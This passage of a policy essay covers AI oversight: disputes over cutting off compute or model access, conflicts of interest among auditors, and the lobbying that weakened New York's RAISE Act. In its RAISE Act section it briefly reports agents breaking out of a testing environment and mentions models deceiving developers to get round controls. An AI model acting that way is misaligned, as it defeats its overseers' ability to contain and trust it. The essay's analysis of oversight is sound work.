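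Cluster staff could follow the same order on a shorter timetable. If they saw a danger, they would suspend the account at once, tell the user why, and have someone outside their team review the case within a few days. Researchers from another centre could do the review, and the NAIRR programme's planned user forum could nominate them, though NSF has not given it that role. In the village studies, communities with cheap and quick ways to settle disputes succeeded much more often than those without them.

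Applicants who are refused computing time need less protection. Reviewers have to choose between good projects, and a second panel might choose differently. An appeal makes sense if a reviewer had a personal interest in the result or misread the calculation of hours, but otherwise the researcher can revise the proposal and apply again.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Developers have even more freedom than cluster operators when they withdraw access to their own models. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers use models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the business on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

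In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both businesses. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor itself of a violation and didn't need to, because their contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

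Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, objected that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic and that the companies were talking.

On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without a new deadline (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and added its most advanced model, Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for how customers use its models and their outputs, but didn't describe them. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms, according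 to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

OpenAI wrote the terms, judged the risk, chose the remedy and then withdrew it. Musk's admission gave OpenAI some basis for concern, but no outsider examined whether the admission justified cutting off Cursor, or whether the new protections would prevent another violation. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, but neither company has confirmed this.

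Suppliers had restricted customers' access to their models before. AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports that Anthropic restricted access for the coding tool Windsurf in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and withdrew OpenAI's access two months later.

A company can reasonably choose its customers, and SpaceX was rich enough to negotiate. The security consultant in the earlier example lacks that bargaining power. If a shared register extended one developer's decision to all the others, she could no longer take her business elsewhere, so she would need an independent review of that decision.

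### Whether training or access should continue during a dispute

If a company can keep training until its last appeal fails, it will finish almost any run before the appeals end. But halting training during appeals would punish the company before anyone had proved a violation. A sensible default is to allow or halt training depending on which would be easier to undo if it turned out to be wrong.

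A company that disputes whether it has to register should register under protest and keep training. Registration reveals little and costs little, and if the company wins, DIGIT can delete the entry and refund the company's share of the costs. The same reasoning supports delaying a fine until the court has ruled. In EU competition cases, companies that appeal can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine immediately.

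A company should normally have to register while it disputes the requirement, but disclosure of its secrets should wait until the dispute is settled, because publication can't be undone. Courts don't always accept that argument for delay. In 2023 a judge let Amazon postpone a public archive of its advertisements while it contested its classification as a very large platform. In March 2024 a higher judge reversed this because the public interest outweighed the possible harm to Amazon. The public would have a similarly strong interest in the details of a dangerous model, but probably not in the layout of a data centre.

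Disputes over halting a model are the hardest to settle. The European Commission's procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They let the Commission order interim measures before it opens a formal case. It can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation.

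CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, objected to this power in the draft in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). It argued that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems, not against the general-purpose models they use, and that providers would have no right to be heard. The Commission kept the power and did not add a hearing.

The group's legal argument is serious, because an implementing regulation can't give the Commission powers that the act withholds. But Article 93 already lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. If a provider challenges an order, the EU courts will have to settle the question.

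The objection about the hearing is stronger. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an authority takes a measure against them, but the procedural rules don't specify how a provider could use that right in an emergency. They don't set an end date for interim measures either.

The cost of a wrongful halt depends heavily on how soon somebody hears the company. Halting the software company's run wastes $4.8 million a day in chip rental. With a 15 per cent chance that the alarm is true, the earlier formula justified a three-day halt if it could be expected to prevent about $82 million of harm. If the halt instead lasted for the 21 days that a provider gets to answer the Commission's findings, an honest company would lose about $101 million. The expected harm would then have to exceed:

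(0.85 ÷ 0.15) × $101 million ≈ $570 million

A regulator that can hold a hearing within three days can justify a halt on much weaker evidence than one that needs three weeks. The regulator should be able to order a halt before hearing from the company, but someone outside the investigating team should have to approve any extension.

In a dispute over licensed model access, the developer can often withhold only the capability at issue. OpenAI did something similar during Cursor's notice period, when it kept supplying existing models but refused to supply new ones. The consultant could likewise keep using an ordinary model while she looked for the hospital's letter.

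### Hearings, courts, arbitrators and technical panels

An agency hearing is the best place to deal with late filings and incorrect addresses, because it costs little and the agency already has the records. Companies have more reason to distrust the hearing when the penalty is large or the agency's own measurements are in dispute.

Courts are more independent and can make a binding ruling on what "large frontier model" means. They are poorly suited to questions such as whether chips ran at 30 or 50 per cent of their peak speed, especially while a training run is still going.

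Arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling, suits contract disputes. An arbitrator who knew computer security could decide the consultant's case in a few days. But the developer would probably write the arbitration clause and appear in many more cases than any one customer, so a neutral body should choose the arbitrator. Arbitration is a poor way to decide who must register, because the public has an interest in the answer and would not be a party to the case.

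A standing technical panel would be a small group of engineers, appointed before any dispute arose, who answered factual questions about compute and models. New York has no such panel. The EU has a scientific panel that raises alerts under the European Commission's *Article 90*, but it doesn't hear providers' appeals. The Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model, but it should avoid choosing those who helped raise the alert about that model, since they would be checking their own suspicion.

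British construction law is a useful example of how specialists can settle disputes quickly. Since 1998, either party to a construction contract has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide it. Both parties must follow the decision unless a court or arbitrator later changes it, so work can continue.

A technical panel could work in the same way, with a shorter deadline when a run is in progress. In the fine-tuning dispute, the panel could establish within a week or two that the laboratory used 9 × 10^25 operations and the insurer 2 × 10^25. A court would still have to decide whose operations the statute counts, but the insurer could register under protest and carry on until the court ruled. If a company refused to show the panel its logs, the regulator would have good reason to halt the run.

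## Conflicts of interest among those who monitor

A monitor has a conflict of interest when a personal stake gives her a reason to overlook a violation or invent one. For example, an engineer on a technical panel may own shares in the company whose logs she is reading, or hope to work there next year.

A monitor has a conflict of interest whether or not she acts on it. Bias skews her judgement, and can come from a conflict or from something else, such as admiration for the company's founder. Corruption is the deliberate misuse of her position for gain, such as taking money to change a figure. In regulatory capture, firms steer a whole rule or regulator towards their own interest. Conflicts are the easiest of these to deal with early, because a regulator can ask in advance who pays a monitor and what she owns, whereas proving corruption requires evidence of a particular act.

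Choosing honest monitors helps but probably isn't enough. Psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however hard they try.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state's pollution control board.

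The scheme had safeguards from the start. The board recertifies audit teams every two years and can strike off an audit firm that files false readings. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

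Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their sample was the 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
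- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

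Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles. They placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without seeming too good to be true. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59 per cent were over the limit and only 19 per cent were in that band. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

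The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the result, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one.

Plants in the new scheme also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the worst offenders, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings.

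The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported in the new scheme jumped just as the bonuses began, which suggests that pay mattered. The changes support one another. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, plants can shop for a lenient one. If the regulator assigns auditors but nobody repeats the readings, a plant can offer a bribe with little risk.

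Auditors invented readings even though certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification had been in place for more than a decade. Legislators writing AI audit laws are likely to choose the same safeguards because they are cheap and let clients keep hiring their own auditors.

Around 30 per cent of plants in both groups filed no audit, and better auditors did not change that. Honest reports had consequences in Gujarat, where the board had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. DIGIT would gain less from honest audits while its penalty is $1,000 a day.

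### Credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to be repaid, had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. The largest agencies charged the bank or company that issued the bond, which could hire another agency if it disliked the first one's view. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

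The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the downgrades alone don't prove that fees influenced the grades. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, offer more direct evidence. They compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

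In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. This weakened the link between giving a good rating and getting paid, but issuers still chose which agency to hire.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing aircraft. The FAA once appointed these engineers itself, but by the time it certified the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and managed them. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control system acted on faulty sensor data.

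A congressional investigation later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees who did certification work, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Conflict of interest was only part of the failure, since Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Congress has since required the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects and has banned managers from interfering with them. Congress kept the delegation because the FAA has too few staff to do all the certification work.

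AI developers' employees are in a similar position when they write the risk assessments that DIGIT reads. Illinois's new AI safety law offers them some help by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Such a channel would suit the 29 per cent at Boeing if the directors were willing to listen.

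### Compute providers that own part of their customers

A compute provider that reports a customer may lose the rent that customer pays, and may lose much more if it also owns part of the customer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all rent computing power to AI developers they have invested in. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it, a stake then worth about $135 billion. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents that the *New York Times* reported. Later funding rounds will have changed these percentages.

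If news of an undeclared training run cut OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, Microsoft's stake would lose $1.35 billion at the October 2025 valuation. That is more than three times what the software company in the earlier example pays for its whole 87-day run.

Competition creates the opposite incentive. Google rents chips to Anthropic while training its own Gemini models, and Amazon and Microsoft also train models that compete with their customers' products. Such a provider could report a customer on thin evidence to delay the customer's next release, or use the customer's logs to learn how it trains its models. The two incentives won't reliably cancel out, and an outsider can't tell which is stronger in a particular case.

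The simplest remedy is to leave providers no discretion by requiring them to report any customer that passes 28 million chip-hours. The regulator could then compare each provider's totals with its electricity use. Staff who don't work on the provider's own models should send the reports, and only to the government. Similar rules would help with Nvidia's tracking of its chips, since any smuggled processor the company finds is one it sold.

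DIGIT would see some of these stakes in New York's register, because privately held developers have to list their larger owners. But if OpenAI sold shares to the public, it might no longer have to list Microsoft, because the New York State Senate's threshold for publicly traded developers is 50 per cent. DIGIT would then have to look up large shareholders in federal securities filings.

### Rivals, and officials who change jobs

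A rival developer has a reason to raise a false alarm. If its complaint led to a three-day halt, the software company would waste $14.4 million in chip rental, while the rival would spend almost nothing. The regulator can treat the complaint like any other alarm, and fine a rival that knowingly files a false one.

The prospect of a future job can give officials and auditors a conflict of interest. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later left for private law firms had, on the whole, pursued cases harder than those who stayed. By contrast, Jess Cornaggia and colleagues found in 2016 that credit analysts who went to work for a company they had rated tended to inflate its rating beforehand.

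The two cases probably differ because of who was hiring. A law firm that defends many clients benefits from hiring a lawyer who has shown she can win cases, whereas the rated company benefited directly from its own good rating. AI evaluators seem more like the credit analysts, because the obvious next employer for someone who tests frontier models is a company that trains such models.

People already move between AI companies and government oversight bodies in both directions. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Neither move suggests impropriety, and a regulator that refused to hire from the industry would struggle to find staff who could read training logs. Regulators can instead keep new officials away from their former employers' files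 for a year and require them to report any discussions about outside jobs as soon as they begin.

### Who pays the regulator

New York's registrants pay DIGIT's costs, which raises the worry that the office will go easy on the companies that fund it. How serious this is depends on whether a company can take its money elsewhere.

Before 2008, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, relied on fees from those banks, and a bank could often change regulators by changing its charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the office's supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, another bank under its supervision, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. A Senate investigation found that the office had been far too deferential to Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008.

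If ten developers share DIGIT's costs equally, as assumed earlier, each pays 10 per cent, not much less than Washington Mutual's share. But a developer can escape the charge only by giving up frontier models in New York, and DIGIT would lose no money if one did, because the state would divide the same costs among the remaining nine, raising each company's charge from $1.04 million to $1.16 million.

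Fees can also pay for staff whom legislators might not fund from taxes. American drug companies have paid fees towards reviews of new medicines since 1992. The Food and Drug Administration used the money to hire reviewers, and approval times fell sharply. For DIGIT, hiring five more engineers at $200,000 each would add $100,000 a year to the fees paid by each of ten developers. A company with $500 million in revenue would hardly notice the increase. If taxpayers funded the same five posts, legislators looking for savings might well cut them.

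The drug fees expire every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry before Congress renews them. New York's law avoids this problem because the state calculates the costs and bills registrants, who get no similar chance to negotiate. The budget still needs the legislature's approval, so fees don't protect DIGIT completely, but compulsory fees seem a better way to fund this office than general taxation.

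Donations are riskier because a donor can decide not to give again. According to the governor's office's announcement, *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), the $30 million in donations to New York's evaluation centre at Binghamton University came from a group led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP. The announcement doesn't name the other donors, and the university credits the whole amount to Secunda.

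Secunda has no obvious stake in a company the centre would evaluate. Bloomberg trained a language model in 2023, but used hundreds of times less compute than New York's threshold. But Secunda chairs the board of Empire AI, the research consortium that the RAISE Act exempts, and Binghamton is one of the consortium's founding members. The centre would therefore be a poor choice to judge whether that exemption is wise.

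The unnamed donors are a bigger concern, because the centre will help DIGIT review safety frameworks and a donor with a large holding in OpenAI or Anthropic would gain from a favourable review. The centre could easily deal with this by publishing the full list of donors and refusing gifts from registrants and their major shareholders. The state's contribution is capital funding, which normally pays for buildings and equipment, so salaries may depend on future gifts. The centre should adopt the rule on gifts before it needs the money.

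### Applying the remedies to a small industry

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas frontier AI has perhaps ten large developers and a handful of organisations that can examine them properly.

Randomly assigning auditors to developers can work even with few auditors. With only three, each has a one-in-three chance of drawing the same developer again the next year, so it has some reason to stay on good terms. But it can't win more work by being lenient, as auditors could under the old Gujarat system, where this was the main fault. The licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose would lack this protection, because companies would choose which one to hire.

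Developers will object to opening their systems to an auditor they didn't choose, particularly one that recently audited a competitor. Letting each developer reject one proposed auditor, with a written reason, would address the most serious cases.

A regulator could bill developers for their audits along with its other costs and pass the money to the auditors. This is easier with ten developers than with hundreds.

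Repeat checks need a different design. In Gujarat, even if each plant counted only once, a team that audited 15 plants had little chance of avoiding a check:

0.8^15 = 0.035

If the regulator repeated one audit in five, chosen at random, an auditor with two AI developers as clients would have a 64 per cent chance of avoiding a repeat in any year (0.8^2 = 0.64). The regulator should therefore repeat a small part of every audit instead. For example, a second team could pick one training run at random from each developer's records and recalculate its compute.

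Rotating auditors adds little when there are so few of them. With three auditors and a new one each year, a developer would return to the first in year four. Congress considered compulsory rotation for company auditors in 2002 but didn't adopt it, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour.

A ban on financial interests also has to cover interests in the audited company's competitors. An engineer who leaves Anthropic with shares shouldn't audit Anthropic, but she may also profit from finding fault with OpenAI. She would have to sell her shares before auditing either company, which can be difficult because private companies often restrict share sales.

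Limits on later employment are hard on evaluators in a small industry. An evaluator who audits three developers in a year and can't join any of them for the next 12 months has given up much of her job market. Her employer would have to pay her more to make up for this, and a central pool would have to cover the extra pay.

Some evaluators take no money from developers but still depend on them. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has said that developers don't pay it for its evaluations, but it has relied on them for access to their models. An evaluator could lose that access after a harsh report, and only a legal right of access removes this conflict of interest.

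### What Illinois and California have adopted

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Annual audits start in 2028. California passed two bills in September 2026. One regulates AI auditors. The other, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which the state will designate independent verification organisations to assess AI systems.

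The table compares the Illinois act with California's law on auditors.

| Remedy | Conflict it reduces | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns the auditor | Shopping for a lenient auditor | No | No |
| A central pool pays | Fear of losing the client's fee | No, but pay can't depend on the result | No |
| Someone repeats part of the audit | Confidence that nobody will notice a false report | No | No, but the state may investigate complaints |
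| Ban on financial interests | Gain from the client's success | Yes, between developer and auditor | Yes, if the interest could impair independence |
| Ban on auditing one's own work | Reluctance to find one's own mistakes | Not expressly | Yes |
| Limits on changing jobs | Loyalty to a past or future employer | No | 12 months before the audit, and during it |
| Compulsory rotation | Familiarity with the client | No | No |

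Both laws leave out the three changes central to the Gujarat experiment. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the findings, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. The act bans financial interests only between the developer and its auditor, so an auditing firm with shares in Anthropic could apparently audit OpenAI. In its report, the firm would have to describe how it manages conflicts of interest and disclose any that its staff have.

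The state may never see the full report, because the developer sends it a redacted copy and, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, no state body has an explicit right to the original. But the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some. Developers may also restrict note-taking and require auditors to read material on site. These are reasonable ways to protect secrets, but they would make the audit harder to repeat later.

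California's law is stricter about individual auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state AI rules without joining a public register, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the independence rules. Accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a prohibited interest. Earlier versions also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

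Illinois requires audits of frontier developers but has no register of the auditors, while California will register auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill on auditors as premature, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber argued that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, so a register could lend credibility to poor work. This criticism is fair when audits cover something as broad as a company's safety culture. California's voluntary scheme will at least convene working groups to identify standards (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

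The criticism is weaker for training compute, because two competent teams using the same logs and accounting rules should reach nearly the same figure. A regulator could therefore start repeat checks with training compute while better standards for the rest develop. Illinois could do this by amending its act to let the attorney general pick the auditor and appoint a second team, with the developer still paying for both.

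## Lobbying and regulatory capture

Legislators decide whether a register has independent auditors, and the companies it would cover lobby them about it. Lobbying means trying to influence what legislators or officials decide, for example by meeting them, commenting on drafts or paying somebody else to do so. It is legal and often useful. For instance, anyone drafting a compute threshold needs to know how developers count operations, and few people outside the companies can explain this.

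Regulatory capture is hard to define. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), uses the term for any process by which special interests affect what the state does. On that definition, a successful campaign by worried parents would count. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a policy is capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. A law that companies asked for therefore isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

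In the classic form of regulatory capture, which George Stigler described in 1971, established firms win rules that keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues also count it as capture when firms get rules weakened or left unenforced.

### How to recognise capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed in 2013 that anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it;
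2. that the policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry acted to bring about the change, and plausibly caused a good part of it.

Successive drafts of a rule, written comments, meeting records and an outside opinion on the reasons given are useful evidence for distinguishing expert advice from regulatory capture. Suppose a draft rule requires developers to report training compute to within 1 per cent. A company objects that failed and restarted runs make this impossible and shows the regulator its logs, and the regulator relaxes the margin to 10 per cent. If an engineer with no stake in the company can read the logs and agree, the company has supplied expertise. Capture becomes a more plausible explanation if the company supplies no data and the regulator drops the figure altogether after several private meetings.

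Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments on some 30 US federal rules with the final texts, and found that businesses influenced the content while other commenters did not. This shows influence but doesn't establish capture, because the businesses may have submitted better evidence.

Some influence leaves no such trail. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023) is a field study of how rules on digital trade got into international agreements. Lobbyists built on ideas that officials already held about the public interest, and officials then wrote the lobbyists' version into their research and the law. Everyone seemed to agree, and alternatives dropped out of the discussion. This probably happens in AI policy too, but it is hard to test because officials who agree with a company for good reasons would leave the same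 records as captured officials.

### Seventeen interviews about AI companies

Wei and colleagues studied how AI companies influence policy in the United States. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people in European organisations. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered.

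Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 interviews. Companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, for instance by running workshops on which risks matter or by publishing their own safety policies in the hope that legislators will adopt them as the standard. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

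Influence through universities came up in ten interviews. Academics often lack the computing power to study large models and depend on companies that have it. Public clusters reduce this dependence, though some of the resources in the NAIRR pilot come from the same companies. Information management, which includes withholding facts about how a company built a model, came up in nine interviews. A register that included those facts would weaken this form of influence.

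Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on AI. More of them feared weak or absent rules than feared rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training runs cost a billion dollars.

These counts show how many experts named a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it has changed a law. The table may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues found interviewees through searches, lists and referrals, and did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. At the time, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on such models. Experts named donations as an important channel in only four interviews, a number that looks too low after the 2026 elections.

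### The RAISE Act from bill to law

New York's RAISE Act is a good case to examine because the state published the text at each stage. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes on 27 March 2025. It required a yearly independent audit and protected employees who reported serious risks. Developers also had to tell the attorney general each year how much they had spent on compute for training frontier models. An examiner could have roughly estimated the number of operations from that figure. The software company's $420 million, for example, would have implied about 3 × 10^26 operations.

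Legislators removed all three provisions before both houses passed the bill in June. According to Mondaq, the audit requirement was still in the version that passed, but the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains no such requirement. The governor therefore can't have removed it.

Legislators also changed the maximum fines. For a first violation, the first text set the maximum at 5 per cent of what a developer had spent on compute for its frontier models, and for later violations at 15 per cent. The June text replaced these percentages with $10 million and $30 million. The maximum for a first violation fell from $250 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $5 billion on that compute, but rose for developers that had spent less than $200 million.

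The industry groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied against the bill before the June vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Intel, wrote to legislators that month calling the bill "unworkable". The printed texts don't record who asked for each deletion.

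After the vote, the groups turned to Governor Kathy Hochul. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York spending on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). On the other side, parents urged her to sign the bill.

New York's governor has the unusual power to sign a bill on the condition that legislative leaders promise to amend it afterwards. Kathy Hochul has done this with about one bill in seven, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* (2025). In December she sent back the RAISE Act with the original text crossed out. The replacement was almost word for word California's SB 53, an AI transparency law from that September, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

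Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders then won some changes to her draft. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, exactly a year after Gounardes introduced the bill.

The table compares the three texts.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Signed, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
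| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | The same | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered | Covered if compute cost more than $5 million | Covered only if above 10^26 operations themselves |
| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Compute figure | Cost, yearly, to the attorney general | None | Only if DIGIT asks |
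| Ban on deploying a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Registration and a dedicated office | No | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees another schedule |

### What the rewrite removed and added

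The most important protection lost between June and March was the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would also have covered most of a developer's own use of a model, which the June text included in its definition of "deploy". The signed act replaces the ban with summaries of the risk. It also omits the June text's provision for court orders, so the attorney general must rely on older laws to stop a violation.

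The definition of a reportable incident also became much narrower. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights, or a serious failure of its controls, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The signed act covers theft only if it results in death or injury. The San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators made the change by copying 12 lines from California's law. It describes a similar late change to the Californian bill as turning an early warning system into paperwork after a disaster.

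The June text would probably have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because agents had broken out of a testing environment. Under the signed act, however, an incident that hurt nobody and did limited damage has to be reported only if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls, and even then an exception for some safety evaluations might apply.

The new revenue threshold helps well-funded start-ups with few sales. A start-up that spent $400 million on training but earned $50 million would have had the full duties under the June text, but under the signed act it has only the lighter duties that apply below the threshold.

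Other changes strengthened the bill. The rewrite added the register and DIGIT, the office that runs it, neither of which was in the June text. The duty to register applies from the start of training, while the June text's duties began before deployment. The rewrite also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

The signed act drops the cost test, which also prevents a gap in coverage from growing as computing gets cheaper. The June text covered a model above 10^26 operations only if its final training run cost more than $100 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, chips like those in the earlier examples would need about 69 million chip-hours to perform that many operations. If their price fell below $1.44 an hour, the June text would not have covered a model just above the threshold.

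Whether this was capture depends partly on which public interest one has in mind. The signed act is better than the June bill at letting officials know who trains the largest models, but clearly worse at stopping a dangerous release. The incident definition is the strongest evidence for capture. Hochul objected in her signing memorandum, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". That is a good reason to make the wording clearer, but not to wait until somebody is hurt before treating an event as an incident.

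The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the technology industry caused the changes. The American Prospect reports that technology interests favouring the replacement language had held fundraisers for Hochul in the preceding weeks. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, blamed industry pressure.

Unnamed sources told Transformer that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked, and that the group preferred some of the original wording to California's. Hochul may also have had other reasons to copy California. Companies would face one set of rules in both states, and President Trump was about to sign an order against state AI laws. The record points to heavy industry influence, but it doesn't show that this influence caused each change.

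### California's SB 1047 and the EU's code

In 2024, California nearly adopted the check on cloud customers that New York lacks. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to operators of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, which the example cluster just reaches. When a customer wanted enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask its business purpose and assess whether it planned to train such a model. The bill also required operators to keep records and be able to shut down the customer's work. In the example, the provider would have had to question the software company before day one.

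The bill also required yearly independent audits of developers and allowed the attorney general to sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the AI Alliance opposed it, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill.

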